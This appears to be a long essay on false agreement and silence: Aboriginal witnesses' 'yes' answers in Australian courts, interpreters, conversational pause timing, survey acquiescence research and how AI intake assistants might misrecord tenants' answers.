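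Michael Cooke, a linguist who interprets for Yolngu people in Arnhem Land, raises this dilemma in *Indigenous Interpreting Issues for Courts* (2002). Many of his examples come from an inquest on Elcho Island in 1990 and 1991, after police shot dead a mentally ill Yolngu man, Ganamu Garrawurra. In another exchange Cooke recorded, counsel said, "But the old man didn't go in the boat, did he?" and the witness, testifying in English, said "Yes." Counsel begged his pardon, and the witness again said "Yes." The interpreter then explained that the witness was agreeing that the old man did not go. Without the interpreter, the record would have indicated that the old man went in the boat.

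Knowing a speaker's first language isn't enough to tell what the answer means. One Yolngu witness at the inquest used both systems. Asked, "You didn't see who fired the five shots?", he said, "Right - yes", but he later answered another negative question with "No", as an English speaker would. The coroner eventually asked counsel for the police to phrase his questions positively. Counsel objected that the witness then testifying, a police aide, was not confused by negative questions. The transcript contradicts this claim. When counsel suggested that the aide had never seen a person speared before, the aide replied, "Yes. I haven't seen. Sorry."

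His second sentence made clear what the "yes" meant. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) uses the same principle to study language models, comparing a model's "yes" or "no" with the full sentence that follows. For questions with a negated evaluative adjective, such as "not good", the models followed the usual English system in 97 percent of cases in English and 91 percent in French, but only 21 percent in Chinese. The study examines answers given by models, so it doesn't show how well they interpret a person's. Still, it suggests that software which treats every "yes" alike will make mistakes when it moves between languages.

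### What an interpreter can and cannot fix

Some false agreement starts with a misunderstood word, and an interpreter can often prevent it. At the inquest, counsel for the police wanted a witness to agree that Garrawurra had once thrown a spear at his brother. Garrawurra had thrown a length of wood that had not yet been made into a spear, and the Yolngu word *gara* covers both. The witness, who had no interpreter because people thought his English was excellent, said that it "wasn't a real spear", but counsel kept pressing until he said "Yes."

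The police aide did have an interpreter when counsel suggested that a wound he had seen was serious. He answered through the interpreter that it was serious for one person to injure another, but that the injury itself seemed quite small. Counsel had called for an answer to "a simple question", but a bare "yes" would have left out his view that the injury was small.

An interpreter can also reduce the pressure without meaning to. Cooke observed that interpreting slows a cross-examination, which gives the witness time to think, and often makes the questions sound more civil. He based this on his experience in court rather than a measured comparison. As an interpreter he had a stake in the matter, but the transcripts he prints support him.

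But he doubted that translation would eliminate gratuitous concurrence. If people said "yes" only because they had misunderstood, he argued, a competent interpreter would solve the problem. When they say it out of politeness or respect for authority, they still have that reason to agree after the question is made clearer. A tenant may understand every word of "The notice came in March, didn't it?" in her own language and still feel it would be rude to disagree.

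One of Filipović's Californian cases shows how this can happen without a language barrier. An officer questioned a suspect entirely in Spanish and did 98 percent of the talking. The suspect mostly said "um-hum". When he hesitated to confirm the confession the officer had described, the officer told him that he had already confessed when he said "um-hum".

### Should an interpreter warn the court?

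If an interpreter suspects that a "yes" is only courtesy, it isn't obvious that she should say so. Cooke asked whether interpreters are responsible for relaying meaning or only for translating words, and he recommended that courts let them explain cultural differences that could cause a misunderstanding. His main reason was that when an Aboriginal witness speaks what sounds like fluent English, the interpreter is usually the only person in the room who can tell that there has been a misunderstanding.

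At the inquest, a witness said there had been a half moon on a particular night. The coroner thought his diary must be wrong, and counsel asked the witness if he was making it up. Cooke writes that the interpreter, who was not there to help this witness, interrupted to say that people in the area used "half" differently. The interpreter suggested that the witness draw the moon, and he drew a thin crescent.

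Lawyers and judges also have serious objections. They want to assess a witness directly, and some fear that an interpreter gives the witness extra time or help. Counsel for the police complained that the aide wanted support to "dream up some explanation" for a contradiction. The coroner called the remark impertinent, but the worry behind it has some basis. Hale describes research on sign language interpreters in Scottish courts, most of them untrained, who sometimes conveyed what they inferred the witness meant instead of what the witness had signed. An interpreter can also misread the lawyer. One told an American attorney that he had already translated a question, not realizing that the attorney was repeating it on purpose.

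Hale's and Cooke's research helped shape the national standards that Australia introduced in 2017, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Achieving justice by overcoming language barriers*. But Yi and colleagues find that current professional codes stress impartiality and accuracy while giving interpreters little practical guidance on tone and nuance.

An interpreter has the strongest case for giving a warning when the problem is one of language. The interpreter knows that "yes" in answer to a negative question may mean "he didn't go", and anyone can check this by asking the question again in a positive form. Telling the court that a witness is only being polite is a claim about his state of mind, and even Eades presented such claims only as probable. The interpreter in the half-moon exchange handled this about right by pointing out a possible misunderstanding and suggesting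 a way for the witness to clear it up himself.

### Machine interpreting

An AI intake assistant that questions a tenant in Spanish and writes up her file in English is both questioner and interpreter, like the officers in Berk-Seligson's study. It has no stake in a conviction, but nobody else is present to notice a mistranslation. If the tenant says "Creo que sí, en marzo" ("I think so, in March") and the file records "Yes, in March", the lawyer will not know she was unsure. Filipović could trace the change from "fell" to "threw" because the Californian transcripts kept the Spanish beside the English.

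The questions need checking in each language as well. In Spanish, a statement and a yes/no question can have the same words in the same order, so listeners rely on intonation to tell them apart. Even if a developer has removed every leading question from the English script, a synthetic Spanish voice with the wrong intonation could make a question about when someone's notice came sound like a statement of the date.

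Research on machine interpreting has only begun to address these problems. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) defines machine interpreting as speech translation produced in real time for immediate use, with no chance to revise it. It notes that current evaluations largely leave out whether a translation suits the situation and achieves what the speaker intended. In *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues at Apple write that speech translation systems have become impressively accurate but do not adapt to circumstances as human interpreters do.

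*Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) reports the most relevant test. Simulated users conversed through AI interpreters, and the conversations were scored on whether the literal meaning, the speaker's intent and the social tone came through. Scores were highest for literal meaning, lower for intent and lowest for tone. Standard translation metrics also missed failures by the stronger systems, so a good score on such a metric is weak evidence that politeness or doubt survived. Giving the systems information about the situation and the culture helped, though not equally in every setup.

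That test used simulated people in general conversation, not court hearings or medical consultations. No courtroom study seems to have counted the tags and hedges that a machine drops, as Hale did for human interpreters. Yi and colleagues' mock trial would be a sensible place to start, since it already has a script, a scoring scheme and results from 50 professionals for comparison.

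## What does a silent user mean?

Jennifer Yalumul's long pauses on the phone with the insurance agent may have been more informative than the "yep" that followed them. People also pause when an automated system interviews them, and the software has to handle each pause somehow, even if only by asking the next question.

### What a pause can mean

Suppose the intake assistant asks the tenant, "Does everyone in your household agree to share their income details?" and she says nothing for three seconds. She may be thinking about who counts as living there. She may be pausing out of respect for a serious question. Her brother rents the back room, and she may not feel entitled to answer for him. She may object to the question but not want to say so. If her husband died in the spring, the word "household" may have upset her. She may not know what "income details" covers. Or she may have already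 explained that her brother won't share his income details, and have nothing to add.

The Australian Human Rights Commission's *On Common Difficulties Facing Aboriginal Witnesses* (2012) repeats a similar list of reasons for silence from a guide for Queensland judges. A silent Aboriginal witness may want time to think, feel she lacks authority to speak on a topic or in front of a particular person, or believe she has already answered. She may also be uncomfortable, disagree, or be too embarrassed to say she has not understood.

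Most of these reasons could apply to anyone, but some are hard to recognize from outside a community. Many Aboriginal communities avoid speaking the name of someone who has recently died, so a widow might stay silent when asked her husband's name, even though she knows it. Eades, Fraser and Heydon add in *Forensic Linguistics in Australia* that Aboriginal societies typically restrict who may share certain knowledge, whereas the Australian legal system seeks as much information as possible in public.

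Sometimes a person who seems silent has replied with a gesture. The Australian Human Rights Commission warns that a quick movement of the hand, eyes or head can go unnoticed in court. On the telephone, the listener can't see gestures and so can't tell a nod from a refusal to answer.

### One pause, two interpretations

Eades writes that in many Western societies, a pause of more than about a second in an interview suggests that the speaker has nothing to say or is making up an answer. In much Aboriginal conversation, whether in English or a traditional language, silence is a positive and productive part of talking. Listeners used to this may expect a well-considered answer after a long silence. Two listeners can therefore draw opposite conclusions about a witness's credibility from the same pause.

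Eades also said, in an interview published by the University of New England, that a lawyer or judge who doesn't understand the silence may not give the witness enough time to answer, and that a jury may think the witness is dishonest or uncooperative.

Courts don't always want jurors to hear about how silence can be misread. Before a 2006 murder trial in New South Wales, where the prosecution planned to call 50 Aboriginal witnesses, Eades wrote a report on silence and gratuitous concurrence. Defense counsel broadly accepted the report but called the features "communication eccentricities" and argued against directing the jury about them. The judge told jurors only that some people have trouble understanding or expressing themselves, particularly if English is not their first language. This missed the point, because jurors can also misread the pauses of people who speak fluent English as a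 first language.

Eades thinks that whether an Aboriginal person uses silence in this way depends largely on the social groups in which they learned to talk. She criticizes judges who decide this from where a witness lives or whether the witness speaks an Aboriginal language. An intake system that guessed from a caller's postcode would rely on the same poor evidence.

### Robyn Kina's untold defense

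Robyn Kina, an Aboriginal woman from southeast Queensland, stabbed her partner, Tony Black, in 1988. He had been extremely violent to her for about three years, and that morning he had threatened to rape her 14-year-old niece. A jury convicted her of murder without hearing her defense, because her lawyers had not managed to get the story from her.

Eades and colleagues report, though, that during the same period she was able to tell a counselor what had happened, and a few years later she told a television journalist who was sensitive to her culture. In Aboriginal societies, they write, people usually seek sensitive information indirectly, through a relationship in which both sides talk, and speed matters less. A lawyer's interview typically consists of direct questions from a near stranger. If the lawyer assumes that a client who pauses has nothing to say, the next question may lead away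 from the subject she was about to raise.

Eades (2003), in *Lawyer-client communication*, found that both Kina and the lawyers tended to attribute their difficulties to personality and intention rather than cultural difference.

The Queensland Court of Appeal decided *The Queen v Kina* on November 29, 1993, more than five years after the stabbing. All three judges found a miscarriage of justice. Two of them noted that none of Kina's lawyers had any training in communicating with Aboriginal people. They held that the difficulties had effectively denied her satisfactory representation or the capacity to make informed decisions.

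The judges blamed "cultural, psychological and personal factors", so the case can't show how much of the failure came from misread silences. Kina had been abused for years and might have had other reasons not to confide in a lawyer. The case does show how serious an omission can be. Her lawyers didn't have the facts they needed, even though she had not falsely agreed to a statement in this part of the story. An intake file with an unexplained blank could leave a tenant's lawyer in the same position.

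### How quickly do people usually answer?

Evidence on timing gives only limited support to the idea that some cultures are silent and others talkative, and that a voice system needs a slow setting for the silent ones. Stivers and colleagues timed replies to yes/no questions in ten languages from five continents for *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009). In all ten, speakers generally avoided both talking over each other and leaving long gaps. Each language's average gap was within a quarter of a second of the overall mean.

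The table shows their figures as reported in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. It also includes a later figure for Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, from *Expanded transition spaces* (Gardner and Mushin, 2015).

| Conversations | Average gap between question and reply |
|---|---|
| Japanese, the fastest of the ten | 0.01 seconds |
| All ten languages | 0.21 seconds |
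| Danish, the slowest of the ten | 0.47 seconds |
| Garrwa, measured separately | 0.75 seconds |

Anthropologists had described much larger differences between cultures. For example, *The Origin of Protoconversation* notes that observers have described speakers in the Nordic countries as relatively silent without measuring it systematically. Stivers and colleagues suggest that people are so sensitive to the tempo of conversation that a fraction of a second can feel like a dramatic difference. Danish was the slowest of the ten languages, but its speakers still answered in under half a second on average. Speaking Danish would therefore explain almost none of a caller's four-second silence.

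This is compatible with Eades, because Stivers and colleagues measured how fast people reply in informal conversation, while Eades is concerned with how listeners interpret a long pause in an interview. An average is also weak evidence about the longest pauses, or about a frightened person talking to an official.

The Garrwa recordings show why it is hard to separate culture from circumstances. Gardner and Mushin studied five conversations, mainly among five elderly women, and often found silences of several seconds that caused no apparent trouble. About half of the silences were longer than 0.9 seconds. But the women had known one another for years and were passing the time on a porch or veranda, with little to get done. They could also reply without a gap when the occasion called for it.

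Gardner and Mushin found similar gaps among Anglo-Australian couples. When one woman asked her partner a question at home, 4.3 seconds of silence followed, though he may have been reading the newspaper. Another couple left silences of up to four seconds while discussing who would have the car. Gardner and Mushin were not confident that culture or ethnicity explained the long gaps, and thought familiarity and a lack of pressure might matter at least as much.

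### How a voice system decides that you have finished

A telephone assistant typically works with two time limits. One sets how long it will wait for the caller to start answering, often several seconds. The other, which is usually much shorter, sets how long a silence can last once the caller has started. A basic system uses the shorter limit like this:

1. The software cuts the incoming sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long, and a voice activity detector labels each slice as speech or not.
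2. When speech begins, the software opens a turn for the caller and transcribes the words.
3. When the speech stops, a timer starts. If the caller speaks again before the limit, the timer resets and the turn continues.
4. If the timer reaches the limit, the software closes the turn and sends the words to the language model, which prepares a reply.

*Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains that people respond so quickly that they must start planning a reply while the other person is still talking, rather than waiting for a silence. Some newer voice systems try to get closer to this by judging whether the words so far sound complete, and wait longer after "It came in..." than after "It came in March." Others learn from recordings of conversations to predict who will speak in the next moment or two. These methods help with unfinished sentences, but "yes" sounds complete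 even when the caller is about to add "but I'm not sure".

Such a caller may well need the extra time. According to the same paper, it takes well over a second to put a sentence together from scratch. If the tenant says "yes" and then starts working out how to qualify it, a limit of 0.7 seconds will end her turn before she can say more, and the file will contain a firm "yes".

A short time limit can also lead an assistant to replace an open question with a leading one. The assistant asks, "When did you get the notice?" The tenant says, "It was..." and stops to work out whether it came before Easter. The timer runs out, and the language model receives only those two words. The assistant apologizes and repeats the question. She starts again, now a little flustered, and is cut off again. After two failures, the script may switch to a simpler question to help her, such as "Was it in March?" She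 says "yes", perhaps because March is right, or perhaps because "yes" is short enough to say before the timer runs out.

The assistant may even match her "yes" to the wrong question. If it asks whether she still lives in the apartment, gets no reply in time and moves on to ask whether the landlord has gone to court, a late "yes" to the first question will look like an answer to the second.

These sequences are inferred from how the systems work and don't come from an experiment. The evidence that repeating a question is risky comes from people questioned by other people. Eades and colleagues criticize courts for assuming that repeated questions properly test whether a witness is truthful, because research on children's suggestibility and on gratuitous concurrence gives reason to doubt that they do. In the insurance case, Cynthia Mirniyowan was silent until an agent insisted on a clear yes,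 and that was enough to make her say yes.

Developers can't simply make every limit very long, because a caller who has finished speaking and hears nothing for four seconds may think the line has gone dead. In an intake interview, however, an awkward wait is a much smaller problem than a wrong date on an eviction file.

### Silence in a text chat

A text chat rarely interrupts anyone, because the user decides when to press "send". But when no message arrives, the software has even less evidence of why. The tenant might be looking for the letter, dealing with a child or waiting for her phone to reconnect, or she might have decided not to answer.

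She can also skip a question without meaning to. If the assistant asks, "When did you get the notice, and are you behind on the rent?" she may type only "around Easter" and leave the second question unanswered. A language model told to fill in every field might then record a guess as her answer. It might put "no" because she didn't mention owing anything, or "yes" because most people facing eviction for nonpayment owe rent.

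Partial answers are harder to spot because they seem to answer the question. If the tenant is asked whether anyone in the home is pregnant, disabled or under five, she might reply, "I have two kids." She hasn't given their ages or said whether anyone is pregnant or disabled, but a form with three boxes could easily record all three as "no".

An abandoned session can cause the most serious error. Suppose the assistant writes, "You got the notice in March and owe two months' rent. Let me know if anything is wrong." The tenant never replies, and after an hour the software marks both facts as confirmed. She may have read the summary and agreed, but she may also have closed the window before it appeared, or seen a mistake and given up. The software has treated her silence as agreement, and the lawyer who opens the file can't tell these facts from ones she actually confirmed.

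European data protection law does not accept silence or inactivity as consent to the use of personal data. That rule concerns permission, but the same reasoning applies to matters of fact, such as the month on an eviction notice. A person who has done nothing has given no evidence that she read the statement, let alone that she believes it.

Even a careful record can include an interpretation. The Australian Human Rights Commission sensibly recommends reading gestures onto the court record, but its example, "the witness has nodded in agreement", assumes what the nod meant. For the tenant's file, "no reply after the summary" would be accurate, and the lawyer reading it would know to ask her about the date.

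## How common is acquiescence in surveys, and what causes it?

Survey researchers put the same question to hundreds or thousands of people, so they can estimate how many would have said yes to anything, whereas judges and linguists must work out what one person meant by "yes" in one conversation. Nearly all of this survey research used human interviewers or forms that people filled in alone, so it can't show how people answer an AI system.

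### Reversing the statement

Suppose a city wants to know whether its tenants get repairs on time. It asks a random half of them to answer yes or no to the statement "My landlord makes repairs on time", and the other half to answer yes or no to "My landlord does not make repairs on time". Because the split is random, the two halves should hold roughly the same views. If 60 percent of tenants think their repairs are on time, about 60 percent of the first half should say yes, and about 40 percent of the second half. The two shares should add up to 100 percent. If they add up to more, some tenants have said yes to a statement they don't believe.

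Call the share saying yes to the first statement y1 and the share saying yes to its opposite y2. The simplest model assumes that a share of tenants, a, would say yes to either statement. All the others answer according to what they believe, and a share t of them believes the first statement. Then:

- y1 = a + (1 − a) × t
- y2 = a + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

Adding the two lines cancels t and gives y1 + y2 = 1 + a, so the acquiescing share is a = y1 + y2 − 1. The first line then gives t = (y1 − a) / (1 − a).

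Suppose 70 percent of tenants agree with the first statement and 50 percent agree with its opposite. Then a = 0.70 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.20, so 20 tenants in every 100 would have said yes to either statement. Subtracting them from the 70 who agreed with the first statement leaves 50 believers among the 80 tenants who answered sincerely, or 62.5 percent. If the city had asked only about the first statement, it would have reported that 70 percent of tenants get their repairs on time, which is 7.5 points too high.

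Each tenant saw only one version, so the calculation can't show which tenants acquiesced. An assistant talking to a single user therefore needs other methods.

### Where the formula can go wrong

The two statements have to be exact opposites. "My landlord is quick with repairs" and "My landlord is slow with repairs" are not, because a tenant whose landlord takes an average time can honestly say no to both. Her answers lower the sum and hide some of the acquiescence. A tenant whose landlord fixes leaks quickly but takes months over paintwork might honestly say yes to both, which raises the sum and makes acquiescence look more common than it is.

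Adding "not" makes a more exact opposite, but people may respond differently to a negative sentence. In a telephone survey of 400 Latino and non-Latino white Americans, *The Influence of Item Characteristics on Acquiescence among Latino Survey Respondents* found less acquiescence when statements contained a negation. Suppose 20 percent of the city's tenants would accept the plain statement whatever they believed, but only 10 percent would accept the negated one. The formula would then give about 14 percent for acquiescence, and 65 percent for belief instead of 62.5. This error is fairly small, and smaller than the error from asking only one version.

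The formula also assumes that nobody says "no" out of habit. If a tenth of tenants always say yes and another tenth always say no, the two shares add up to 100 percent and the formula gives zero. So a is the surplus of habitual yeses over habitual noes.

Finally, acquiescence has to be unrelated to belief. The figure of 62.5 percent is right for the whole city only if the 20 tenants who would say yes to anything get their repairs on time as often as other tenants do. If none of them do, the true share is 50 percent, and if all of them do, it is 70 percent. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, use a different correction that would give 60 percent here. It averages the 70 percent who accepted the first statement and the 50 percent who rejected its opposite, which in effect assumes that half of the 20 get repairs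 on time. The survey answers alone aren't enough to determine which figure is right.

### How large is the effect?

Hill and Roberts, two political scientists, studied how much acquiescence distorts research on conspiracy theories and political facts. Of the 28 published studies they found that had asked people about a false or conspiratorial statement, 27 had used an agree/disagree, yes/no or true/false question. They then asked 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China, randomly giving each person either the original wording or its reverse. For 52 of the 53, more people seemed to hold the belief when they could express it by agreeing rather than by disagreeing. Four of their American results show how much the gap can vary.

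| Belief | Accepted the statement | Rejected its opposite | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FBI director told Congress about new Clinton emails on October 28, 2016 | 64% | 22% | 42 points |
| Presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat | 80% | 52% | 28 points |
| Donald Trump would not say at the third 2016 debate whether he would concede | 53% | 32% | 21 points |
| Ordinary people sometimes need to be a little violent to get votes counted correctly | 24% | 12% | 12 points |

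In the simple model, this gap equals a. When people can answer "not sure", the gap is also safer to use than the sum of the yeses, y1 + y2, because "not sure" answers make that sum too small.

The FBI director did write to Congress that day, so acquiescence made the public look better informed than it was. When a story is invented, acquiescence makes people look more gullible than they are. Only the question about government planning of the September 11 attacks showed a gap in the other direction, and Hill and Roberts suspect that they had reversed it badly.

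Their data also contradict the assumption that acquiescence is unrelated to belief, since people acquiesced more to headlines that suited their own politics. For invented stories that the mainstream press had covered widely, the link between people's politics and their belief in the story was 45 percent weaker in the reversed version. A researcher who used only the original wording would have mistaken some acquiescence for partisan conviction.

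The size of the effect depends heavily on who is answering. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein repeated part of the experiment in August 2025 (*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, 2026). On the online platform that supplied the original American sample, the average gap was about 12 points, compared with 15 in the original data. On a second panel, whose respondents have a better record of honesty and attention, it was about 5. So 5 points is probably a better estimate than 15 of human acquiescence on true/false questions about election news. The rest of the gap may come largely from people who click through surveys for the money.

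Neither figure can be carried over to an intake interview, because most of these people had no personal knowledge of what the FBI director did, whereas the tenant was at home when the letter came. David Mirrawana agreed to much else in the insurance call but corrected the salesman about where he lived.

Acquiescence on questionnaires predicts some kinds of consent but not others. Morales (2026) found that, across several rounds of a survey, it predicted whether people gave consent concerning their Social Security records, but not whether they agreed to physical measurements or to giving biological samples. Perhaps people think harder before agreeing to a blood test than before agreeing to paperwork. If so, a "yes" to sharing income details is more likely to be automatic, and an intake office should be more wary of it.

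### Saving effort

Jon Krosnick, an American survey researcher, explains acquiescence as a way of saving effort. To answer a question carefully, a person has to understand it, search her memory, reach a judgment and choose a reply. Someone who is "satisficing", or settling for an answer that is good enough, may search her memory only for reasons to agree, or skip the search and give whatever reply seems expected. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* notes that Krosnick allowed for both a lack of motivation and the difficulty of the task.

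This doesn't explain why the easy answer should be "yes" rather than "no". *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one possible explanation, a theory that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it, then reconsider it in a second step that takes effort. Someone too tired or bored for the second step would be left agreeing. To understand "You got the notice in March", the tenant would have to think of the notice arriving in March, and she would need a further moment to ask herself whether it did.

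Some of the survey results fit well with the idea that people fall back on "yes" when they don't already have an answer. Hill and Roberts found larger gaps in China than in the United States, and suggest this was because many of the conspiracy theories concerned American events that Chinese respondents had never heard of. In China, the gap reached 43 points on whether Barack Obama was born abroad. Cruz and colleagues asked Americans about a rumor that almost everyone had heard in 2024, that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. In the better panel, reversing the statement made no significant difference.

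Laziness explains other results less well. If it were mostly responsible for acquiescence, paying people for correct answers should reduce the effect, but Hill and Roberts still found acquiescence when they offered money. Harder questions should also produce more acquiescence. *The Influence of Item Characteristics* tested this with eight features of wording, and long statements, unfamiliar terms and words with many syllables had no significant effect. Ambiguous wording reduced acquiescence. Cross-national research published in 2019 found more acquiescence among people who took a stronger interest in the interview, which is hard to explain if people acquiesce to save effort.

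The evidence that less educated people acquiesce more is weaker than it once looked. In the 1950s, researchers concluded that Americans with less schooling were more authoritarian. *The American Voter*, a 1960 study of elections, showed that they only appeared so because they agreed more often with statements in general, and agreeing counted as authoritarian. Hill and Roberts at first also reported a link between low education and acquiescence. But the company that ran their survey had entered −3105 as the education level of 14 people who had chosen "none of the above", which distorted the result. Hill and Roberts (2025) corrected the error and found that the most educated people seemed to acquiesce most.

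Cruz and colleagues, who had found the error, doubted that postgraduates were really so agreeable. They got the same result again on the original platform, even among people who had passed every attention check. In the better panel, they found no link between education and acquiescence. They concluded that some respondents on the original platform were probably inventing their degrees and paying little attention to the questions. Education may still matter in other kinds of surveys, but these experiments no longer support the claim that less educated people acquiesce more.

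### Deference to status

The sociologists Gerhard Lenski and John Leggett proposed in 1960 that people agree with an interviewer who seems to be their social superior. In a survey in Detroit, they found that respondents of lower status were more likely to agree with two contradictory statements. Several later studies failed to find this difference. Even where it appears, it doesn't establish deference as the cause, because people of lower status have usually had less schooling too, and the effort account would predict the same pattern.

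A better test would measure how respondents see the interviewer. Rachel Davis and colleagues did this in a telephone survey of 401 people, and Johnson, Lee and colleagues (2016) presented the results at a conference. About a quarter of respondents were non-Latino white, and the rest were Mexican American, Puerto Rican or Cuban American in roughly equal numbers. Everyone heard 80 statements on varied subjects and rated each from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). The researchers measured acquiescence as the share of statements a person rated 6 or 7.

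They also asked respondents to guess the interviewer's age, gender, education and whether the interviewer was Latino, and used the replies to work out how similar each respondent felt to the interviewer and which of the two seemed to have the higher status. If deference causes acquiescence, respondents who placed themselves below the interviewer in status should have agreed more. These respondents made up 58.5 percent of the sample, but the study found no support for this prediction. Feeling socially distant from the interviewer made no clear difference either.

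The interviewers' own characteristics also explained little. Older interviewers, and those who placed more value on sincerity, at first seemed to get more agreement, but both effects disappeared once the analysis accounted for who the respondents were.

The respondent's age, education, ethnic group and language did predict acquiescence. College graduates gave a 6 or 7 to about 12 fewer of the 80 statements than people who had left school before seventh grade. Cuban Americans gave these ratings to about 10 more statements than comparable non-Latino white respondents, and Mexican Americans and Puerto Ricans to about 6 more. Each year of age had a statistically clear but very small effect. Other studies disagree about its direction. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence among younger people, while most earlier research found more among older people.

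These results count against deference as a general explanation, but the study has several weaknesses. Only 8.3 percent of the people approached took part, and people who accept a long telephone survey may be unusually agreeable. There is no mention of reversed statements in the presentation, so someone who sincerely agreed with many of the 80 statements would count as acquiescent. So would someone who tends to give extreme ratings.

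The interviewers are a bigger problem for testing Lenski and Leggett's idea. All 21 who gave information about themselves said they were Latino, and more than a third had no education beyond high school. The study is therefore weak evidence of how a poor Latino respondent would answer a white professional. Respondents also guessed the interviewer's education correctly only 23 percent of the time. An interviewer reading out statements over the telephone has little visible status and no power over the respondent, unlike a police officer or the salesman whom Mirrawana was a bit scared to refuse. Deference could therefore have a large effect on answers in those encounters even if it has almost none in an opinion poll.

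Comparisons between ways of conducting surveys also give little support to the deference account. If deference caused acquiescence, we would expect more acquiescence when the interviewer is in the room. According to *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode*, one review found no difference between postal, telephone and face-to-face surveys, and two other research teams found more acquiescence by telephone than face to face. Hill and Roberts found plenty of acquiescence in online surveys, which had no interviewer. Some of those respondents may have been deferring to the researchers who wrote the questions, assuming that such a specific claim must be true. Cruz and colleagues tested a version of this idea for highly educated people and found little support.

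### Cultural norms

People may also agree because they learned that contradicting someone is rude, whatever that person's status. In *Response Effects in Polite Cultures*, Debra Javeline (1999) tested for acquiescence using a 1997 nationwide survey of 1,986 adults in Kazakhstan. Ethnic Kazakhs made up 47 percent of the sample and ethnic Russians 34 percent. In six experiments, she compared different forms of the same question. She found acquiescence across the sample, but it was stronger among Kazakhs than among Russians.

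A difference like this can create a false disagreement between two groups. Suppose half of the Kazakhs and half of the Russians support a policy, but 30 percent of the Kazakhs and 10 percent of the Russians say yes to anything. By the logic of the formula, 65 percent of Kazakhs and 55 percent of Russians will agree with a statement in favor of the policy, and a newspaper could report a 10-point ethnic divide that doesn't exist. If the statement had been against the policy, Kazakhs would have looked 10 points more opposed to it than Russians. Javeline preferred questions that present both sides and make people choose.

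Her experiments are good evidence that the two groups answered differently, but weaker evidence that politeness was the reason, because Kazakhs and Russians in 1997 also differed in many other ways, including their first language and history under Soviet rule.

The same difficulty arises with Latino respondents in the United States. Researchers often cite *simpatía*, a value placed on smooth and pleasant relations, as an explanation. In the telephone study, people who had grown up speaking Spanish and gave the interview in Spanish gave ratings of 6 or 7 to about seven more of the 80 statements than people who had used English for both. Once the analysis accounted for language, Mexican Americans and Puerto Ricans no longer differed clearly from non-Latino whites. Johnson and colleagues treat language as a sign of cultural context, which is reasonable, but the Spanish wording of the statements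 or the scale could also have encouraged agreement. Davis, Lee and colleagues later surveyed 1,296 Latino Americans to look for specific cultural causes, but in *Individual-Level Cultural Factors and Use of Survey Response Styles* they still described the reasons for the difference as unknown.

Comparisons of many countries find that culture plays some role in acquiescence, but they differ on which aspects of culture matter. *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, a study of 55 cultural groups in 33 nations by Smith, Vignoles and colleagues, found that the pattern depended on the question format. On ordinary agree/disagree scales, acquiescence was strongest in cultures that favor harmony, similarity to other people and openness to their influence, as the politeness account predicts. But when the questions described a person and asked "how much is this person like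 you?", it was strongest in cultures that favor self-reliance and consistency.

Findings on hierarchy also conflict. One comparison of ten nations, which Smith and colleagues review, found more acquiescence where people were less accepting of inequalities in power. The 2019 research found the opposite, with considerably more acquiescence in countries with strong norms of deference. It also found more among individuals who value conformity and tradition, so it is some of the better evidence that some deference is a social rule people learn and apply to interviewers in general.

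Nationality probably has a modest effect on acquiescence. If people in some countries agree more, those countries should score high on questionnaires about unrelated subjects, such as anxiety and commitment to an employer. Fischer, Fontaine and colleagues (2009) tested this with 18 measures in *An Examination of Acquiescent Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Research*. The average correlation between countries' scores was only about 0.10, which they called small but systematic.

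Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak, in *Acquiescence response styles*, analyzed answers from almost 40,000 people in 20 European countries. Differences between countries in corruption and collectivism accounted for 15 percent of the variation in acquiescence. The link with collectivism, roughly putting the group before the individual, fits the explanation that people agree out of politeness. The link with corruption is more surprising, but people who have learned to be careful around officials might well find it safer to agree with an interviewer. Most of the variation had other sources, including education and conservatism, so a person's country would be a poor guide to how readily they agree.

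## Do people agree falsely with machines?

Some causes of false agreement should apply whoever asks the question. A tenant who is tired, or who doesn't know what counts as "the notice", can say "yes" to software as easily as to a lawyer. Politeness and deference are harder to predict because they depend on how people regard the questioner, and researchers have made opposite predictions about machines.

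According to one theory, Computers Are Social Actors, people are as polite to machines as they are to other people, without thinking about it. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who developed the theory in the 1990s, argued that human brains evolved when only living creatures behaved socially, so a machine that talks to us or praises us triggers the same automatic responses as a person would. If they are right, a tenant may find it awkward to contradict an intake assistant even though she knows it is software.

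People might instead relax with a machine because nobody is there to judge them. *It's only a computer* (2014), on clinical interviews with an animated "virtual human", proposed that people would be less afraid to disclose things and would do less to manage the impression they made. A tenant who felt that way should have no trouble telling the assistant that it has the wrong month.

### Politeness toward computers and robots

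Nass et al. (1999), in *Are people polite to computers*, based their test of the first prediction on an observation about human interviews. People give more positive and less varied answers about an interviewer when the interviewer asks the question than when a third party does. If people are polite to computers too, they should rate a computer more highly when that computer asks for the rating.

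Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the original version of the experiment, published in 1994. Stanford students read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a quiz. The computer told every student that they had answered eight of the 12 questions correctly, and praised its own teaching. A third of the students then rated the computer's performance on the same machine, a third on an identical one in another room, and a third on paper. Those who stayed at the first computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who moved to the second gave it 4.5. Each group had only ten students.

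Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people at a Dutch university, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. She suggests that people are polite to a technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. Some earlier results fit this, since researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 but not to robots in 2021. But she also counts a text chatbot tested in 2003 as no longer new, which is hard to accept.

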